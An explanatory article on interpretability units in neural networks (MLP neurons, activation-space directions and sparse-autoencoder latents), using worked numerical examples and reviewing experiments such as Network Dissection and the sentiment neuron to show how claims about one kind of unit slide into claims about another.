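# Neurons, directions and dictionary latents: what interpretability experiments show about each

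## What are a neuron, a direction and a dictionary latent?

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. The network's inner state at any moment is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so to describe it in words, researchers have to pick out some part of it and attach a meaning. They mostly pick a neuron, a direction or a dictionary latent. A neuron is a single computing element that is part of the network's design. A direction is a weighted mixture of many of the numbers. A dictionary latent comes from a second network, which researchers train on the inner states of the first.

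Researchers call all three "features", and often use the same word for the property that the part supposedly represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, a property humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition but warned against settling on one too early. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition, under which a feature is a geometric structure in the network's activity that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Using separate words for the part and the property avoids some of this confusion. A unit is the object inside the network, whichever of the three it may be, and a concept is the human-nameable property,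 such as positive sentiment, that someone says the unit represents.

### The transformer layer and its neurons

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer changes it in two steps: an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the stream and leave what was there in place. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, apart from a rescaling step,

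h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point. Barez and colleagues credit this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token or one image. The residual stream is one place to take such a vector.

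The inside of the MLP is another. In the original transformer design the MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of that list, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the length of the stream. The neurons are the entries of the long list, measured after the nonlinearity. The entries of the vector that the MLP finally sends back to the stream are not neurons. (In image models the word means one unit or one channel, a channel being the same detector applied at every position in the picture.)

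Many recent models use a gated version of this design, most often the one called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what one such neuron does. It has three weight vectors, g, u and w, which stay fixed once training ends. For an input x,

gate = g · x, up = u · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function t / (1 + e^(−t)). It is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is very negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) calls g and u the neuron's readers and w its writer. Only the activation varies from token to token. The readers g and u determine which inputs make it large,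 and the writer w determines how it then changes the stream. The architecture does not require w to resemble g or u.

A neuron's activation can be positive in two different ways, because the gate and up values can both be positive or both be negative. If the gate is 2 and the up value is 3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.28. If the up value is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.28, so the neuron adds a vector pointing opposite to w. If the gate is also negative, at −2, SiLU(−2) is about −0.24 and the activation is positive again, at about 0.72.

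Gerstner and Schütze found a case where this matters in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. One neuron there has an output vector that closely matches the model's vector for the token "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its up value negative, so it mostly wrote the reverse of "again". Gerstner and Schütze could see no pattern in the text when both values were positive, but they could when both were negative, which happened in 17% of cases. The strongest of these often came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next token, for example after "once". These cases would not appear in a list of the neuron's largest positive activations, the usual tool for describing neurons.

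### Directions, and when axes mean something

A direction is a vector v of length one in some activation space. Its value on an input is v · h, the projection of the activation vector h onto v. If h is (3, 4), the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 5 and the direction (0.8, −0.6) has the value 0. Two or more directions span a subspace, such as a plane.

The architecture doesn't single out particular directions to study, so researchers have to construct them. An old method from work on word embeddings (vectors that represent single words) subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and treats the difference as a gender direction. Another subtracts the average activation vector over negative film reviews from the average over positive ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this approach concept-based because researchers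 start from a concept and look for a matching part of the network. They contrast it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first split the network into parts and then study what each part does. Subtracting two different vectors always gives a direction, whether or not the model computes anything with it.

A neuron has more than one direction. Inside the MLP it is a coordinate axis, and in the residual stream it corresponds to three vectors, g, u and w. "The neuron's direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one.

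Neurons are axes, and axes are worth studying inside the MLP because its nonlinearity treats them differently from all other directions. ReLU, the simplest nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A network that used rotated axes would therefore compute something else. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that is singled out in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. They add that a privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

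The residual stream has no such step. If someone rotates the whole stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model still computes the same function, but the stream's coordinates are entirely different. In theory, then, coordinate 412 deserves no more attention than a random direction.

In practice, training can give some axes of the residual stream a special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. Rotating the finished model at random barely changed its performance, so the computation did not depend on the axes. They also trained models with random rotations placed between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well,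 and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* points out, rotating the parameters, training and rotating back yields the same model under plain gradient descent but a different one under Adam. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), models generally use these extreme coordinates to predict common tokens.

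### Dictionary latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of ingredients. Researchers run the original model on a great deal of text, collect its activation vectors at one place, and train the SAE on them. For an activation vector h,

z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = b′ + Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first line is the encoder, which turns h into a long list z. The function f, often ReLU, sets many entries of z to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of the matrix D, each weighted by its entry in z, to produce the reconstruction ĥ. In the loss, the squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the other term penalises large entries in z, so that only a few stay active for any one token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually hold the columns of D to length one, since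 otherwise training could shrink z, stretch the columns to match, and lower the penalty without making z sparser.

The list z is normally much longer than h. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. Because the SAE took these activations as input, each column of D was a mixture of neurons. Other SAEs take the residual stream as input, so each column of D is a direction in the stream.

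A dictionary latent is one entry of such a dictionary. It has three parts: an encoder vector eᵢ (a row of W), a threshold that determines when it switches on, and a decoder vector dᵢ (a column of D). The encoder and decoder vectors generally differ because the decoder vectors of different latents can overlap, and the encoder vector can correct for this. Suppose latent 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0) and latent 2 has (0.6, 0.8). When only latent 2 is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto latent 1's decoder vector gives 0.6, even though latent 1 is absent. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) gives 0 in this case and still gives 1 when only latent 1 is present at strength 1. It points about 37 degrees away from latent 1's decoder vector.

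The trick no longer suffices if we add a third latent with decoder vector (0.8, 0.6), because the same encoder vector gives 0.35 for it. A threshold of 0.4 would still keep latent 1 off, but at double strength the third latent would produce 0.70 and switch latent 1 on by mistake. Real dictionaries contain thousands of latents that overlap like this.

SAE designs differ mainly in the threshold. In a ReLU SAE, the learned offset b sets the threshold, and the penalty in the loss lowers the values even of latents that clearly apply. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, so whether a latent is on depends partly on the values of the other latents. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse middle layer, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing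 a single activation vector.

The encoder and decoder are not part of the original model. They affect its computation only if a researcher replaces h with ĥ, which is never a perfect copy, or adds dᵢ to the stream. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left open whether models are in some basic sense made of the dictionary's elements or whether the dictionary is a convenient description after the fact.

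### Polysemanticity, superposition and the linear hypothesis

Researchers usually justify training a second network, when the first already has neurons, by noting that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a neuron is called polysemantic depends partly on what an observer counts as one concept. Definitions also differ. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation affects behaviour tied to both concepts, while much of the literature looks only at what makes the neuron respond.

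The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks trained to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

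The pentagon arrangement makes concepts interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at strength 1, projecting onto either neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of zero. If concepts are rare, two of them seldom appear together, and a later nonlinearity can filter out much of this false signal.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons, although people often treat superposition and polysemanticity as one phenomenon. Superposition needs only more concepts than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that it can occur in word embeddings, which have no privileged axes and therefore no neurons to be polysemantic. Barez and colleagues write that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, which is right inside an MLP, since having more concepts than neurons means that some neurons must represent more than one concept.

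The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, also fails. In the simplest case, two neurons represent two concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons take part in both concepts, even though there are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own. Bricken and colleagues give a case in which training favours a polysemantic neuron. A single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The same researchers trained models in which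 only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains the neurons of real models. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1.

Directions and dictionaries both rest on a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form it says that some concepts correspond to directions: the projection onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations shifts behaviour accordingly. The strong form says that all concepts work this way, so that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

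h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α says how strongly its concept is present. This is the sum that an SAE tries to recover. The gap between the two forms is wider than it looks. Suppose the activation vector is just αφ₁ + βφ₂, with the two directions perpendicular. Anyone can then read off α + β by projecting onto φ₁ + φ₂, suitably scaled, although no third ingredient ever went into the sum. Being able to read a quantity along a direction does not make that direction one of the model's building blocks.

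In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes two more claims within the hypothesis. The first is that each concept occupies a single dimension. The second is that representations are mathematically linear, meaning that concepts combine by addition and a concept's vector is longer when the concept is more strongly present. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. Days of the week, for instance, might lie on a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and their representations could still add and scale linearly. Barez and colleagues list successful probes and steering experiments that support the weak form, along with many representations that fit no single direction, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

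### Four ways to examine a unit

Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a concept from activation vectors, to test whether they contain information about it. The other three methods change activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by replacing its value with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Activation patching copies a unit's value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or holds a unit at a high value, to change what the model does.

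Researchers apply all four to all three units. The units differ in what researchers measure, what reaches the model, and where the unit came from.

| Unit | What one measures | What it writes | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number after the nonlinearity; in a SwiGLU layer, SiLU(gate) × up | That number times a fixed output vector, added to the residual stream | The architecture, which fixes the slot; training fills in the weights |
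| Direction | The projection v · h | Nothing, until a researcher adds a multiple of v | The researcher |
| Dictionary latent | zᵢ, the encoder's output after the threshold | zᵢ times the decoder vector dᵢ, into the reconstruction ĥ; it reaches the model only if a researcher puts it there | A second training run |

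## How does a claim about one unit become a claim about another?

The literature calls neurons, directions and dictionary latents "features", so a claim about a neuron can become a claim about a direction or a dictionary latent without a new experiment. Researchers have added these meanings one after another since about 2020, and the older ones are still in use.

### How the word "feature" spread

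Early work on image models studied single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to papers from 2013 to 2018 that found units whose activations matched visual concepts people could name. By 2020, "unit" could already mean more than a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input and adds that the essay's features are directions, "and often simply individual neurons".

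These definitions are compatible because every neuron is also a direction, one of the axes. But the evidence for the claim about directions came mostly from neurons. The main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at different angles.

The same essay describes a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron. The network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, so in that layer the concept has at best a direction.

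In 2022 Elhage and colleagues redefined "feature" again, this time as a property of the input, which the network represents as a direction. Their preferred definition still referred to a neuron, but one in a larger network that nobody may ever have built. Olah later conceded, in Anthropic's 2024 updates, that the paper's definition of a linear representation had conflated being one-dimensional with combining by addition.

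In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reasoned that if some directions are interpretable, there may be a basic set of directions from which the more complex ones are built. They called the members of this set features and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for them. They also called the encoder's output the "feature activation" and a column of the decoder the "feature direction". The word "feature" now covered both a direction that the model was supposed to contain and an entry that the autoencoder had learned in a separate training run. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the annotated lyrics of a rap about interpretability methods, is more careful and calls a decoder column a "candidate" feature direction. According to its commentary, people treated SAEs as the whole field from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025.

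Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four usages of "feature" in mechanistic interpretability:

- individual neurons
- linear directions in activation space
- dictionary elements, which they consider the dominant current usage
- circuit components, the nodes of a subnetwork that explains some behaviour

The last of these is more a role than an object, because a node in a circuit can itself be a neuron, a direction or a dictionary latent. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In their own argument, they define a feature as any subspace and leave it to experiments to show whether a given subspace means anything.

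The word "neuron" has also started to change meaning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the entries of a sparse autoencoder "neurons" in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define their terms clearly, but someone who reads "a neuron can be polysemantic" outside the paper can't tell which network it is about.

Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. Someone who trains a dictionary and finds a latent for sarcasm, for example, will be inclined to think that the model uses that latent to handle sarcasm. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron could check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information.

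### Two neurons and three ways to remove a concept

A very small example is enough to separate the units. Take a layer with two neurons whose activations can be negative, as they can in a SwiGLU layer. The layer represents concept X along the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) and concept Y along v = (0.6, −0.8). Both directions have length one, and they are perpendicular. With two concepts in two dimensions there is no superposition, so none of what follows depends on it. The activations are

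neuron 1 = 0.8X + 0.6Y

neuron 2 = 0.6X − 0.8Y

and projecting onto u and v recovers the concepts:

X = 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2

Y = 0.6 × neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2

If X = 10 and Y = 5, the activations are (11, 2). Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves (0, 2), so X falls from 10 to 1.2 and Y changes from 5 to −1.6. Projecting out u instead subtracts 10u, or (8, 6). That leaves (3, −4), so X = 0 and Y is still 5.

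A dictionary for this example could have three latents, with decoder vectors u, v and s = (u + v)/√2, or about (0.99, −0.14). Latent values cannot be negative. An SAE might well learn something like s if X and Y often occur together. When X = Y = 5, the activations are (7, −1), and the dictionary can rebuild them with 5 on u and 5 on v, or with 7.07 on s alone. The code with s uses one latent instead of two and has a smaller total (7.07 against 10), so it is sparser by either measure. In that code, latent u is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing, whereas projecting out the direction u from the same activations removes all of X.

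In an intermediate case, with X = 10 and Y = 5, the dictionary can use 10 on u and 5 on v, for a total of 15, or 5 on u and 7.07 on s, for a total of 12.07. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but the usual SAE penalty is lower for the second. Latent u therefore has the value 5 although X is 10, and ablating it removes only half of X. In general, when X is at least as large as Y and neither is negative, the exact code with the smallest total puts X − Y on latent u and √2 × Y on latent s, so latent u measures how far X exceeds Y even though its decoder vector is exactly the X direction.

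(A trained SAE could only approximate this code. The value of latent s would have to be √2 times the smaller of X and Y, which a one-layer ReLU encoder cannot compute exactly.)

| Input | Activations | After zeroing neuron 1 | After projecting out u | After ablating latent u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 10, Y = 0 | (8, 6) | X = 3.6, Y = −4.8 | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 0 |
| X = 10, Y = 5 | (11, 2) | X = 1.2, Y = −1.6 | X = 0, Y = 5 | X = 5, Y = 5 |
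| X = 5, Y = 5 | (7, −1) | X = −0.6, Y = 0.8 | X = 0, Y = 5 | X = 5, Y = 5 |

A paper could describe any of these interventions as "ablating the X feature". Researchers who tested only inputs without Y would get identical results from the direction and the latent, and might reasonably conclude that the two are the same. Real dictionaries have related problems, known as splitting and absorption.

### From "fires on X" to "is the X neuron"

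Suppose both concepts range from 0 to 10. Y alone can raise neuron 1 to 6 at most, so every input that raises the neuron above 6 contains X. Anyone who looks at the neuron's strongest examples will see X every time and will want to call it the X neuron.

That label implies that the neuron carries only X, which is false here. On an input with X = 10 and Y = 0, zeroing neuron 1 changes Y to −4.8. Any behaviour that depends on Y will change, and the experimenter may well attribute the change to X.

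The label also suggests that X is located in this neuron, and ablation can't settle that either. Neuron 1 contributes 0.8 times its activation to X. With X fixed at 10, it contributes 6.4 when Y is 0 and 8.8 when Y is 5. If Y can be negative and equals −5, the two neurons' activations are 5 and 10, so neuron 1 contributes 4 and neuron 2 contributes 6. An ablation study could therefore rank either neuron as the larger contributor to X, depending on how much Y the test inputs contain.

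Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and distinguish two searches. One starts from a concept and looks for the units that are active on all its instances, while the other starts from a unit and looks for everything that activates it. In their illustration, tigers activate entries 1, 2 and 4 of a dictionary, but cars also activate entry 4, so finding a unit that is active on all tigers doesn't show that the unit means "tiger".

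Researchers can reasonably infer what a neuron means from when it fires if they do further tests. For the curve neurons, Olah and colleagues also used synthetic images to check that straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response. They identified a curve-detecting procedure in the incoming weights, and they found that later neurons for circles and spirals used the curve neurons as expected. They then set the weights by hand to follow that procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They still allowed that some other, rare stimulus might activate the neurons.

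A neuron can also respond selectively to X and still be dispensable. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective cells. They contrast this with a 2020 study of image networks in which changing single interpretable units altered the model's behaviour. So the neuron is sometimes the right unit, but the list of its strongest examples looks the same whether or not it is.

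### From "X can be read or changed along this direction" to "the model uses this direction for X"

In the example, projecting onto u gives X exactly. But if the next layer reads only v, X is perfectly readable and has no effect on anything. This happens in practice. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties they didn't need for their task, and others in which a probe's accuracy didn't reflect how much the information mattered to behaviour.

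A probe can also be perfectly accurate on its training data along the wrong direction. If Y equals half of X throughout those data, neuron 1 equals 1.1X, so dividing its activation by 1.1 gives exactly X, as does dividing neuron 2's activation by 0.2. Almost any direction in the plane would work equally well, and the resulting probes differ only on inputs where Y is not half of X. At X = 10 and Y = −5, for example, the probe on neuron 1 gives 4.5 instead of 10.

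Conversely, a network can store a concept along a direction even though no projection recovers it cleanly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis in two. Linear representation means that concepts enter the activations linearly, and linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover them. Classical results show that if only k of m concepts are present at once, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them, provided the decoder may be nonlinear. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

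Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them because it shows that something downstream responds, but it doesn't show what that something responds to. Suppose the next layer reads only s, so that it receives (X + Y)/√2. Adding 5u to the activations raises this quantity by 3.54, and projecting out u from (11, 2) lowers it from 10.61 to 3.54. Adding 5v also raises it by 3.54, because the layer responds to the sum of the two concepts. A researcher who tested only u would find that steering and ablation both work, and could easily report that the model uses u to represent X, even though the layer has no separate use for X.

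To discover this, the researcher has to vary Y while holding X fixed, or try v as well as u. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test generally. They distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, which requires a statement of what the unit is supposed to do. Researchers can use that statement to predict which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, the claim that this layer responds to X alone implies that adding v will have no effect, but here it has one.

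Joshi and colleagues describe a cruder form of the same mistake, in which researchers claim they can control a concept because they can decode it. These researchers have measured a correlation, but they would have to intervene to measure the effect they claim.

### From "the latent is active on X" to "adding its decoder vector shows what the latent does"

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how this works. The language model is given passages on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. Accurate predictions show that the description matches when the latent is active. Ronge and colleagues stress that they don't show how the latent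 affects behaviour.

Steering is supposed to close this gap. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Ronge and colleagues set out to replicate on an open model, researchers raised a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum value. Before the change, the model answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Afterward, it answered "Walk across the bridge". Anthropic's researchers have described such experiments as a way to verify their interpretations, so steering is used to check labels as well as to control the model.

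There is a good argument for checking a latent's label against its decoder vector's effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training does not use a decoder vector's effects later in the model. If a vector learned from activations alone also pushes the output in the way the label suggests, two independent sources of evidence agree. They made that agreement one of their requirements for a useful dictionary.

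Steering, though, tests the decoder vector. The researcher adds that vector to the activations without using the encoder or its threshold, so someone who had never trained an SAE could add the same vector and get the same result. On the input with X = Y = 5, adding 5u doubles X, and any layer that reads X will respond. This is a sound result about the direction u, but it can't show what latent u contributed to the reconstruction on that input, which was nothing because the latent was at zero.

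Latent s poses a different problem because it is active whenever X and Y are both present. A labeller who notices only X will call it an X latent. Adding 7.07s raises X by 5, which seems to confirm the label, but it also raises Y by 5, which the labeller will miss without measuring Y. A more careful labeller might call it "X and Y together", and the steering results would fully match that label. But if later layers read X along u and Y along v, and nothing reads the combination, s has no separate role in the model's computation. The dictionary contains s because X and Y tend to occur together, and using one latent for both incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using two.

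Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. It argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation seem likely to find features of the activations. In the example, s is only a feature of the activations, even though its label and the steering result match.

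People are most tempted to infer a latent's effect from its activity when they already believe that the latent has a single meaning, which should show up in both. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) calls this the monosemanticity assumption, that every represented variable has a single meaning in a good description of the model. The essay notes that the assumption is hard to state precisely because nobody has made clear what counts as a single meaning.

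### Variables that fit in no dictionary

One might hope that better dictionaries will solve all this, and that a good enough SAE would list exactly the variables that the model computes with. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on mechanistic interpretability, argues that such a list may be impossible even in principle. Write a for the activation vector, cᵢ for the value of the model's i-th variable and fᵢ for its direction. People commonly assume that

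- each variable is a single number, cᵢ
- a projection recovers it, so that cᵢ ≈ fᵢ · a
- the activation vector is the sum of all the variables times their directions, a = Σ cᵢfᵢ

Bushnaq's point is that the sum doesn't follow from the other two assumptions, although many people treat it as if it did.

The counterexample is an imaginary language model that represents a thousand animals in a subspace of only fifty dimensions, spanned by directions for attributes such as size and furriness. The elephant direction is a mixture of these attribute directions. Some circuits in the model read animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room is bad for people with allergies. The size direction may also serve circuits that deal with houses or economies. Each of the 1,050 animal and attribute quantities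 is a single number that circuits can read by projection, and the model uses all of them.

But the animals and attributes cannot all be terms in one sum. The animals alone account for the whole activation vector in this subspace, and so do the attributes alone, so adding both gives a vector twice as long as the actual one.

The same thing happens in the two-neuron layer. Suppose three later circuits read X along u, Y along v, and s. When X = Y = 5, they receive 5, 5 and 7.07. If a dictionary used these numbers as its latent values, it would reconstruct the activations as 5u + 5v + 7.07s = (14, −2), when they are actually (7, −1). Halving every value corrects the reconstruction, but then no latent's value matches what its circuit receives. The circuit that reads X would also appear to get half its input from latent s. In Bushnaq's model, a halved dictionary would connect the elephant circuit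 to all fifty attributes as well as to the elephant entry, and each attribute circuit to all thousand animals, though only a few of these connections would be active at a time.

Critics objected that the attributes are the real units in this model and the animals are just common combinations of them. They argued that if "elephant" is only a bundle of attributes, the model has no notion of an elephant apart from its properties and can't properly represent a tiny or pink one. Bushnaq replied that the model can still add a "tiny" vector to the elephant vector. The two would interfere by roughly 1/√50, or 0.14, which is the typical overlap between random directions in fifty dimensions. Calling the attributes basic also doesn't help someone understand the elephant circuit, which would appear as fifty separate connections with no obvious common purpose. The disagreement is partly about what to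 call a unit, and the arithmetic is the same on either view.

Bushnaq guessed that real models often work this way, reasoning that a language model seems to consist of many circuits and there is little reason to expect them to share one set of directions, but gave no measurements. The suggested remedy is to split the weights into simple circuits first, and then see which directions each circuit reads and writes. In the imaginary model, this would find both the animals and the attributes.

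## Which claims about single neurons did later tests weaken, and which held?

Researchers interpreted single neurons long before they had sparse autoencoders, so others have had plenty of time to check their conclusions. The best-known claims date from 2013 to 2023, and most concern networks that are tiny by current standards.

### Random directions and rotated axes

A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for neurons and then for random directions in two image classifiers, a small network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, a larger one trained on photographs. In both, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron. One random direction in the digit network, for example, responded most to digits with a loop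 at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the layer's activation space as a whole.

They judged the resemblance by eye, from a handful of images per unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured it instead. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and whole scenes. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its own values. They scored the neuron on each concept by dividing the area shared by these regions and the concept's marked regions by the total area the two covered. A neuron counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04. They measured a layer's interpretability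 by the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

Bau and colleagues then replaced the 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet with 256 random perpendicular directions. The number of concepts fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if Szegedy and colleagues were right. Partial rotations gave smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of interpretable units fell in both. When the researchers retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original.

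A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and human raters accepted only 71% of the automatic labels in that layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But the same threshold applied to both the neurons and the random directions, so its leniency can't easily explain the gap between them. Neurons in these networks do match nameable concepts more than random directions do.

The original observation also held up. The top images along a random direction often look alike, but their similarity turned out to be weak evidence about what the direction represents. The network classifies equally well without the alignment, so the rotation experiment doesn't show that it needs its detectors.

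### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time and keeps a running state, here made up of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call these numbers neurons, although they don't belong to an MLP layer. One of them tracked sentiment so well that a threshold on it classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly. A classifier that used all 4,096 reached 92.88%.

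Radford and colleagues also held the neuron at fixed values while the model generated reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

They inferred from the gap of 0.58 percentage points that this one neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. But the comparison shows only that the other 4,095 neurons add little to a classifier that already has the sentiment neuron, which would also be true if those neurons held a complete second copy of the same information.

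To find out, someone had to remove the neuron and see what the rest could do. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this on four sets of reviews, training a new classifier each time:

| Neurons given to the classifier | Film review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews (MR) | Customer reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
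| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points, and slightly raised it on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 neurons picked at random, and most did better than a classifier using only the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was evidently spread across many of the model's neurons.

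They also found a problem with the label. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons from 91.76% to 52.17%. The model's final state depends heavily on the last few words, so it is a poor measure of a whole text's sentiment. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

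But Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the input of a separate classifier, not from the language model itself, so their results don't weaken the evidence from the steering experiment. They also trained their own copy of the model and found a similar neuron with the opposite sign, so the original was not a fluke of one training run.

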